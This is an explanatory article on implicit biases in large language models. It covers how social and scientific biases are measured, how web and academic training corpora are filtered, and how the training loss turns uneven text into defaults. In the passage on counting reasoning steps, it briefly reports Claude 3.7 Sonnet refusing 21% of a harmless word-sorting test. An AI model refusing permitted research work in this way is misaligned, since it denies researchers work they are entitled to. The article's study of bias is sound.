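# Implicit biases in foundation models trained on web and scientific text, and where they come from

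## What an implicit bias in a language model is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Some people, places, organisms and findings fill millions of pages in this collection while others hardly appear, and the model learns this unevenness along with the grammar. Researchers use the term implicit bias when the unevenness skews a model's answers in a way that no user requested and that is not stated in the answer. Most of the early measurements concerned social stereotypes. Later work extends to medicine and science, where a model may keep proposing the same organism or the same kind of conclusion.

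### How developers build a language model

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the corpus. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

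The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x) = P(x_1)\cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

The product of many small probabilities is hard to work with, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. One of the main bias tests uses this log-probability.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For example, the developers of the open OLMo 2 models trained them first to imitate sample answers, then to favor the preferred of two answers, and then to solve tasks that a program can grade. During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can test the model at different stages. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints in *Tracing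 LLM Bias across Training*. "Foundation model" is the wider term for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and it includes both language models and models of genes or molecules.

### Three kinds of implicit bias

An implicit bias is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs that no one requested and that is not stated in the outputs. A single story about a male surgeon is not evidence of bias, but 90 male surgeons in 100 stories about surgeons might be. If a user asks for a mouse study and gets one, the use of mice is not an implicit bias, because the user requested it.

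The word "implicit" comes from psychology, where it refers to automatic associations in the mind. Applying that meaning to a program is risky. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use the word to describe an indirect way of measuring associations, without implying anything about conscious or unconscious states.

The first kind of implicit bias is a social association, which ties a group of people to a trait or role. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 label sixteen words with "white" or "black", it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". The second kind is a human-like error of judgement, such as giving too much weight to an authority's opinion or to the latest piece of information. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tests for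 these errors with clinical case notes altered to invite them. The third kind is a scientific default, a favoured organism, method or conclusion that appears whether or not the question calls for it. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat almost always paired words like "scientific" and "effective" with Western medicine and "superstitious" with traditional Chinese medicine, scoring 0.98 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

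A bias in a model's outputs is not, on its own, evidence that the bias came from the training corpus, because models can also form biases while they are being used. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which models assigned job candidates from four made-up ethnic groups and received feedback on each hire. The models developed biases about the groups during the experiment, even though every candidate was equally likely to succeed.

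An implicit bias is a skew in a finished model's output, whereas an inductive bias, a term from learning theory, is the kind of rule a learning algorithm tends to settle on when limited data leave many rules open. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), then trained it further to predict gravitational forces. The force predictions implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, which means the model had no inductive bias toward Newtonian mechanics. Every learner needs some inductive bias, and engineers can choose it. For example, *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to that work, makes spatial smoothness a condition for learning the Newtonian picture.

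### The reference standard

We can call a model's tendency to favor one answer a bias only if we have something to compare it with. Suppose a model receives 100 research questions that call for an animal study and names mice in 80 of its proposals.

The model's choices can be compared with the published literature. If 80% of published animal studies on those questions use mice, the model matches the literature and shows no bias by this standard. If the published share is 60%, the model exaggerates scientists' existing preference for mice by 20 percentage points. Matching the literature would not make the model's choices good, because laboratories use mice partly because the strains, reagents and earlier results already exist.

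No single percentage is right for all of biology, so the comparison has to be made separately for each research question. Mice cannot vomit, so they are a poor choice for studying vomiting, but their short lives make them useful for studying ageing. The choice of animal might be sensible in all 80 proposals or in only 50.

A researcher could instead ask working biologists the same questions. If they name mice 65 times, the model favors mice by 15 points more than they do. But biologists read the same literature and also consider cost and which animals their lab already has, so agreement with them wouldn't show that the model's answers are correct.

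Another baseline is chance. If the prompt lists five species, a model choosing at random would name mice 20% of the time. A model that names mice 80% of the time therefore has a preference, but this comparison does not show whether the preference is bad, since scientists are not expected to choose organisms at random. If the prompt lists no species, the baseline cannot be calculated until someone decides which animals count as options.

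Published findings also depend on the choice of standard. Jia and colleagues treat the tilt toward Western medicine as a bias because their standard is an equal spread of good and bad words. Someone who used evidence from clinical trials as the standard might call part of the same score accurate. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a result in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, produced a Black patient 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so Black patients would also be overrepresented in a realistic set of cases, relative to their share of the population. The bias is the difference between 97% and the true share of sarcoidosis patients who are Black.

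### Three measurement designs

Current tests grew out of work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues took word lists from psychology experiments and scored each target word by its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, and European American names as more pleasant than African American names. This method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often withhold, and it does not show what a model will write after post-training.

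**Paired sentences.** The researcher writes two sentences that differ in one loaded word and checks which the model finds more probable. One pair that Yahia and colleagues use reads "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", with "diligent" in the other version. Over N pairs they compute

$$\text{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P(x_i^{\text{stereo}}) - \log P(x_i^{\text{anti}})\right]$$

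where each log-probability is adjusted for sentence length. A positive value means that the stereotyped versions are more probable on average. The common benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use pairs like this, and their scores rise above 0.5 when the stereotyped version wins more than half the time. The design works on base models and on young checkpoints that cannot yet answer a question. Its weakness is that "lazy" and "diligent" differ in more than their bearing on Italians. A common word tends to get more probability than a rare one whatever the sentence is about.

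**Matched prompts.** Here the researcher keeps a task fixed, changes one detail and looks for a change in the answer. An item might be a single emergency-room note that exists in two versions, one for a low-income patient and one for a high-income patient. If f is 1 when the model recommends a scan and 0 when it does not, the effect of the detail over N cases is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(\text{case}_i, A) - f(\text{case}_i, B)\right]$$

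*Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a large test in which nine models made 1.7 million recommendations for 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes changed the triage priority, tests or treatment even though the clinical facts were identical. Because only the profile differed between versions of a case, a reliable difference in the recommendations shows that the profile caused it, but not what in training made the models sensitive to it.

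**Choices against chance.** The model picks from a known set of options many times, and the researcher compares its picks with the chance baseline. For the mice, with five species on offer and 100 independent proposals,

$$z = \frac{0.80 - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 / 100}} = 15$$

so the observed share lies 15 standard errors above chance. (The proposals must really be independent; asking one question a hundred times does not count.) Researchers apply the same logic to the papers that models cite. Models also tend to favour whichever option comes first, so careful studies shuffle the order.

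### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model whether it holds a stereotype is simpler but can miss an implicit bias, because post-training directly targets such questions and a model can learn the approved reply without losing the association. In one experiment cited in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), GPT-3.5 completed sentences as "women are nurses as men are surgeons" but labelled the same sentences as wrong when asked to judge them.

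*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) measured a related gap, between how altruistic models say they are and how they choose. Across 24 models, the average self-rating on a questionnaire was 77.5% altruistic, but the models chose a generous option over a selfish one only 65.6% of the time. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because one averages agreement with statements and the other counts choices. Still, the gap varied widely between models (Grok 4 Fast scored 89% on the questionnaire and 56% on the choices), so no single correction would predict each model's choices from its self-rating.

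Bai and colleagues began from the same problem. GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on the standard benchmarks. On questions that lacked the information to single out a person from one group, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 an indirect task, which they adapted from the Implicit Association Test that psychologists use on people. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two group labels after each. For gender and science, GPT-4 put "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

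$$\text{bias} = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43$$

Zero means no association and 1 means a complete one. (When a model uses one label more often than the other, the printed formula, which divides by the number of words each label received, gives a slightly different result from a division by the length of each word list.)

The study covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 33,600 unique prompts. Scores leaned toward the stereotype for 19 of the 21, and larger models tended to have larger scores. A second test measured decisions. For example, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggested which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The decisions went against the marginalized group more often than the 50% expected by chance, though this bias was weaker than in the word pairings. GPT-4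 was less biased when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no instead of a comparison, and it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time.

### Counting reasoning steps

Both of these tests measure the model's final answer. The human version measures reaction time, because people sort words more slowly when the required pairing goes against a familiar association. Lee and Lai adapted this approach to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by counting reasoning tokens instead of measuring reaction time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted their paper in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab. Lai (2026) explains in *When AI Hesitates* that they did this because outputs alone don't show how a model reaches them.

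The prompt in their test lists men's and women's names along with career and family words, and tells the model always to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse. It then gives one name to sort, such as "Steve". A model that follows the instruction gets every item right in both conditions, so only the length of its reasoning can differ. The study ran ten such tests, using the associations from the 2017 embedding work, with 20 phrasings of each prompt. This required 12,920 calls to each of three commercial models, and two open models ran locally.

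OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction contradicted the stereotype. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, with effect sizes between 0.53 and 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.72, in eight tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens on the stereotyped pairing in seven tests, including all those on race and gender. It also refused 21% of the items, and it often identified the task as an Implicit Association Test in its reasoning. The main analysis excludes refusals.

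It is debatable how much this shows about bias, because the extra tokens also appeared for flowers and insects, so the measure picks up familiar pairings in general, including harmless ones. Token counts are also an uncertain measure of effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which deleting half of the written steps barely hurt performance. Dang et al. (2026) offer a more specific account in *The First Impression Problem*, which found that a first guess formed from the question alone can set off redundant reasoning. If "Steve" prompts a guess of "career" and the instruction demands "family", the model would probably reason for longer. The token count would then reflect a learned association, which is roughly what Lee and Lai propose, though they did not test this mechanism.

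The human test on which the model tests are based is also disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions on 39 topics that attributes scores more to people's deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than to automatic prejudice. The model tests can be justified on other grounds, but their resemblance to the human test is not evidence that they are valid.

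### Whether associations predict decisions

A model that pairs "Ben" with "office" in a word-association task may still treat male and female applicants alike. Earlier research found little correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in the applications that use them.

Bai and colleagues tested the link by having GPT-4 do the word task and the decision task in one prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of zero, the probability would be about 73% at the maximum score. The result is statistically solid but narrow. It covers only one model, and the decisions involve content similar to the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Because both tasks were in one prompt, the word pairings may themselves have influenced the decision.

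Jia and colleagues repeated the exercise with medical material. Their reported odds ratios are all below 1 (0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race), meaning that higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory decisions. Their abstract, however, states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. The paper notes the inverse relationship and suggests that strong cues trigger safety training, but reversed coding of one variable would produce the same pattern. Topics with higher average association scores did not consistently show more decision bias either. Socioeconomic status had a high association score (0.56) and the lowest decision bias (0.12), while religion had a low association score (0.18) and the highest decision bias (0.40).

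Across 24 models, Andric found a correlation of only 0.22 between association scores and altruistic choices, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.57. On the association test, 42% of the models scored above 0.9, which left little variation to correlate. The study therefore did not find a link, but it does not rule one out. By contrast, *RPAM* (2026) proposes an association metric with, according to its title, "high predictive validity in downstream outputs", though the models it covers include small, old ones such as GPT-2.

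Association scores also change with a model's settings. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word test to newer systems with and without written reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 with GPT-4.1 to 0.13 with o3, but these are two different models. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. An association score therefore describes a model under particular conditions. It is best used as a first indicator of a problem, as Bai and colleagues call it, and showing that a model makes biased decisions requires testing those decisions.

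## What the training text contains and what it leaves out

A language model can learn associations only from the text it is trained on, and developers discard most of the text they collect. The research institute Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents when it built the corpus for its Olmo 3 models and kept about 3.2 billion, or one in 80, according to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). Much of the rest was spam, copies of other pages, or writing in languages other than English. But the kinds of filters that remove such text also remove ordinary writing, and more of it from some groups of people than from others.

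### What developers disclose

Outsiders know these figures because Ai2 publishes its training data. In November 2026, Ai2 announced five small models in *Introducing Olmicro*, also with public training data. Leading commercial developers keep their data private. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) noted in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* that OpenAI and Google did not release the training data of GPT-4 or Gemini.

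Companies also disclose little about their filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports to learn how developers remove harmful text before pretraining. They found no method mentioned for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 or Mixtral. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without describing them. The older C4 corpus is available both filtered and unfiltered, so anyone can check what its word list removed. The survey predates today's models, but it found that disclosure was declining.

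The audits below therefore examine open corpora. Applying their results to a commercial model means assuming that its developer filtered text in a similar way. This is plausible because GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used the kind of quality classifier that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) analyses. However, outsiders cannot check how current models' training text was filtered.

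### The make-up of one corpus

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is called Dolma 3 Mix. In the table below, the pool is the text that remained after cleaning, and the mix is the text the models trained on.

| Source | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
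| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Code and mathematics make up a larger share of the mix than of the pool because Ai2 repeated them. The average token of mathematical web text appears about 4.5 times. Wikipedia supplies only about one token in 2,400, but the quality filters for many corpora also favor text written in its style. Ai2 kept only English web pages and PDFs, and used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia.

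The exact counts depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) used the same corpus with a different tokenizer, left in some repeated passages, and counted 6.35 trillion tokens, 75% of them from general web pages.

After this first stage, Ai2 trained the models on another 100 billion tokens. About 58% of these came from sources labelled synthetic, such as machine-written exercises and reasoning.

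### From the web to the pool

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly copies part of the public web. Ai2 took 104 of its snapshots, ending in December 2024, and used a program to extract the text from the page code. Ai2 then used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, and further rules to remove documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or very repetitive. A language identifier kept only documents with English text. Together these steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. *Olmo 3* reports only the combined reduction, so it is unclear how many documents were removed because of their language.

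Rules like these often keep or remove whole documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, excludes a mostly good document if a small part of it crosses any of the thresholds.

Language identification can also remove English text. The identifier gives each guess a confidence score, and developers commonly drop documents that score below a chosen threshold. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which this "cleaning" erases non-standard and minority English. The audits described below found the same tendency in real language filters.

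Ai2 next removed duplicates. Deleting exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. Ai2 then deleted near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled version of each, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it trimmed long passages that recur across pages, which removed another 14% of the text.

Deduplication reduces mechanical repetition in the training text, so a press release that a thousand sites copy word for word counts roughly once. It leaves in place the unevenness that comes from many people writing about the same thing, because a claim that a thousand writers put in their own words still counts a thousand times.

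### How a quality classifier works

Most pipelines then score the remaining documents with a quality classifier. The usual design needs two sets of examples: a small reference set that the developers consider good, and a sample of ordinary web text. A program learns to tell them apart, scores every document by how much it looks like a member of the reference set, and keeps the top fraction. As Nait Saada and colleagues show, a perfect classifier would give document x the score

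$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of x in the reference set and in the web sample.

A document's score depends on how unlikely it is in the web sample as well as how likely it is in the reference set. Suppose document A has a relative probability of 4 in both sets, while document B has 1 in the reference set and 0.1 in the web sample. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.91. A is more typical of the reference set, but B scores higher because it is so unlike ordinary web text. A classifier of this kind gives lower scores to writing that resembles most of the web, regardless of its quality.

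Developers choose the reference set. LLaMA's developers used Wikipedia. For Dolma 3, Ai2 used explanations from a Reddit forum and three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Much of the text in those collections came from OpenAI's models. A page therefore counts as high quality in Dolma 3 if it reads, roughly, like a helpful explanation or a chatbot's answer. As a result, the style of older commercial chatbots helps determine which human writing a newer model learns from.

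A second design starts by prompting a large language model to grade text. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, the model rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the ratings. The small model uses little enough compute to run on billions of pages, but it can process only 512 tokens at a time.

Developers set very different cut-offs. FineWeb-Edu's standard threshold is a score of 3. For OLMo 2, Ai2 used web pages from the top 10% of a classifier's ranking, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, applies a similar classifier with an extremely low threshold, only to remove noise. For Olmo 3, Ai2 ranked pages separately within 24 topics and made the cut gradual. In one example from its report, Ai2 dropped the bottom 40% of a topic and included the top 5% seven times.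 Ranking within topics stops one subject from crowding out another, but it doesn't help authors whose style scores poorly within their subject.

FineWeb-Edu's score seems to depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7% of the pages crossed the threshold of 3 only after the rewrite. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting may also have tidied the content, so the figures are approximate, but average scores rose for all three classifiers tested.

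Part of the problem lies in the original ratings. On 100 documents, human raters gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. (The sample overstates the typical gap, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.)

### Whose writing the filters remove

The clearest audit concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for text in this variety and tested 16 automatic filters. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove such text than text in mainstream white American English. Surprisingly, two of the other three use Wikipedia as a reference, so a formal reference set does not always make a filter more likely to remove African American Language.

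The dialect's share of documents was tiny in every corpus. It was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which applies little filtering. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passes the educational classifier. This drop of about thirtyfold is the best available indication of how a strict quality filter affects a dialect. Even these shares are probably too high, because native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts.

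The text that survives filtering can also misrepresent the dialect's speakers, because it contains little everyday speech and a good deal of performance. The checkers judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect. At least 12% of the documents that the search flagged in C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics.

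Filters for harmful content show a different pattern from quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier sampled an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. A widely used word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, partly because it deletes sentences with sexual terms. A toxicity classifier that Ai2 used for an earlier corpus removed 0.9% of the mentions of the women and 0.3% of those of the men. For Perspective, another widely used classifier, the difference was negligible.

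Quality filters removed far more text, including a larger share of mentions of men than of women. With Wikipedia as the reference set, the filter removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. With OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had recommended, the figures were 44.6% and 33.1%. The filters left most of the harmful sentences in place, about nine in ten when Wikipedia was the reference set.

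The imbalance before filtering was much larger than any of these percentages. In the raw samples, 79% of mentions were of men and 84% were of people the study classed as Western. Some of this imbalance comes from the method, which could only recognise people with entries in Wikipedia and Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. Still, a filter that removed a few percentage points more of the mentions of one sex than of the other would barely change the ratio. For gender, the web's own imbalance probably matters more than the filter, but the filter makes a large difference for African American Language.

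Losses by region are harder to measure, because most web addresses do not reveal a country. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to assign a region to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, and succeeded for 26%. Among pages that declare their own locale, even the most reliable labels matched the declaration only 41% of the time. An audit of how a filter treats writers from Kenya, for example, would therefore rest on a minority of pages with uncertain labels.

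The evidence on differences between languages is somewhat stronger. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and found that levels of quality and commercial content differed, although all the text had gone through the same pipeline. A single quality cut-off would therefore be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. Large-scale studies of quality classifiers for Arabic remain limited, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025).

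### How benchmarks set the proportions

After cleaning the text, developers decide how much of each kind to use. Ai2 based much of this decision on test scores. It trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions. It then used a statistical model to estimate which mixture would give the best average result, within a limit on how often any text could repeat.

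The procedure sharply increased the share of web pages about science, mathematics and software. Among programming languages it favored Python over Java. A topic that no benchmark covers has no way to earn a larger share, however many people care about it. Deas and colleagues make a similar point about dialect: the common benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, so developers have little incentive to keep African American Language. (A later section takes up the measured effects of such choices on finished models.)

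### The scientific part

General web archives hold relatively little scientific text, so developers collect it separately. For Olmo 3, Ai2 ran a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. The crawler followed each site's rules for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. Text extraction and filters for language and spam reduced the collection to 160 million documents. Ai2 then removed duplicates and documents with private information, and finally dropped those that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This left 108 million documents, or 45% of the original collection.

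Each of these steps affects what a model learns about science. A subscription-only paper is included only if a free copy exists, such as a preprint or a file on the author's website. Research in other languages is deliberately excluded. The rule about tables and numbers also removes material that is mainly data, such as catalogues of measurements. "Academic PDF" is a broader category than "journal article" because a crawl of university sites picks up many other documents.

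For a paywalled paper, the corpus may contain only a web page with the abstract. An abstract gives the main finding and usually leaves out most of the methods and failed checks. Ai2's earlier source of papers, peS2o, mixed full papers with a larger number of records with only a title and abstract. The new crawl replaces peS2o with full documents, which should help, but only for papers that are free to read. The published record is also skewed toward positive findings, as discussed in a later section.

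Preprint servers are also unevenly represented. arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computing, has its own line in the Dolma 3 table, while the servers for biology and medicine do not. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, call arXiv's full text a standard component of pretraining corpora. They therefore left it out of their study of machine-written hypotheses, since a model might remember what a paper had proposed.

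Less formal fields are not always covered worse. Bao and colleagues found that a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, an earlier Ai2 corpus, covered the vocabulary of their social science material better than that of biology or chemistry. But vocabulary is a crude measure, because social science shares many words with newspapers, while biology has thousands of gene names that appear almost nowhere else.

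The composition table does not list papers by year, so the weight of older work has to be inferred. The sources stop at different dates: Wikipedia in March 2023, the arXiv papers in April 2023, and the web pages and PDFs in December 2024. Reviewers, textbook writers and journalists had fourteen years to write about a finding from 2010 before the last of these dates, but only weeks to write about one from November 2024. Older papers would therefore have more text written about each of them, even if no one preferred older work. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined more than 270 training datasets in *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models*, and they list data latency and the difficulty of tracing where data came from among the field's systematic problems.

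### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct. They retracted more than 10,000 in 2023, a record at the time according to a count by *Nature*, and most came from a single publisher, Hindawi. This is a small fraction of the literature, but retraction rarely removes a paper from the web. The publisher normally leaves the article online with a notice, and copies in repositories or on personal pages may carry no notice.

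*Olmo 3* lists no check against retraction records among the cleaning steps for its PDFs. Quality filters would not catch retracted papers either, because a fraudulent article can read just like a sound one. If a journal retracts a paper after the corpus's cut-off date, the corpus can contain the paper but not the retraction notice. Corpora of this kind therefore very likely contain retracted papers, though how many is unknown.

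In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had raised similar concerns. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. They also asked the model repeatedly whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. Its answers leaned toward yes about two-thirds of the time.

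GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer assistants can look up a paper's status on the web, so the rates may be quite different today. The test also does not show the cause. The notices may have been missing from the training text, or the text may have included them without the model learning to link them to the papers. OpenAI has not released the corpus, which would settle the question.

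## How uneven text becomes a model's default assumption

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text in its corpus, whether or not that text is right. If papers mention knockout mice ten times as often as knockout zebrafish, the best prediction gives mice about ten times the probability. Sampling settings can then make the model choose mice almost every time. This arithmetic explains most of how uneven text becomes a default assumption, but it doesn't explain everything models do.

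### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining tries to minimize a quantity called the loss. At each position in the corpus the model assigns a probability q to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(x_t \mid c_t)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and c_t is the text before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model predicted it with high confidence, and a lot if the model gave it a probability near zero.

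Now take a single context c that occurs many times, and let p(w | c) be the fraction of those times that the token w comes next. The average loss on that context splits into two sums (leaving out "| c" on the right to save space):

$$L_c = -\sum_w p(w\mid c)\log q(w\mid c) = -\sum_w p\log p \;+\; \sum_w p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

The first sum depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second sum is never negative. For any positive u, log u is at most u − 1, so Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. The second sum is zero only when q equals p for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

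Suppose "we generated knockout" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "mice" 80 times and "zebrafish" 20 times. A model that gives "mice" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). The loss is 0.69 for an even split and 0.93 if the model gives "mice" a probability of 0.99, so training pushes the model toward 0.8 from both sides. This would happen even if mice were the wrong animal for most of those experiments, because the loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true or sensible.

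Real models do not reach this minimum. Most long passages occur only once, so a model has no table of frequencies to copy, and it has to use the same weights for many similar passages. It therefore bases its predictions about a new research question on similar text, which is how a default can reach a question no one has written about.

The argument also implies that models trained on data with different counts should learn differently. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports controlled experiments on models that learn to compare two entities, in which changing the composition of the data changed which phases of learning appeared and when.

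### Reporting bias

Even a perfect copy of the corpus would give a distorted picture of the world, because people leave out what their readers already know and write about what is unusual. Researchers call this reporting bias, and usually trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme. The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", an example that *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

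*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention color less often for objects with one typical color than for objects that come in several. Similarly, a scientific paper may discuss the one gene that responded to a drug at length and barely mention the thousands that did not.

Reporting bias affects some judgements more than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events hardly appear in text, so models correctly give them low probability. Distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones is harder, because writers underreport likely events and overreport unlikely ones.

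Earlier studies found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some of this bias. One possible reason is that larger models are better at telling contexts apart. A description of a particular lawn might mention brown grass, but a sentence about what color grass is will usually include "green". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* argues that scale does not overcome reporting bias in models that combine images and text, for kinds of reasoning that go beyond common sense.

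### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a corpus consists of 1,000,000 short windows of text. The word "knockout", which refers to an organism in which researchers have disabled a gene, appears in 10,000 of them.

| | Mouse | Zebrafish |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with the species | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Windows with the species and "knockout" | 4,000 | 400 |
| Windows expected with both if the words were independent | 200 | 50 |
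| Observed divided by expected | 20 | 8 |
| PMI | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 | log₂ 8 = 3 |
| Share of "knockout" windows with the species | 0.40 | 0.04 |

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Zebrafish appear with "knockout" eight times as often as chance would predict, and mice 20 times as often, so by this measure the mouse link is 2.5 times as strong. But when a model continues a sentence about a knockout, its preference is closer to the ratio in the last row, where mice lead by ten to one. The other factor of four arises because mice appear in the corpus four times as often overall. A species can thus become the default partly because people write about it a lot, including in passages unrelated to the question.

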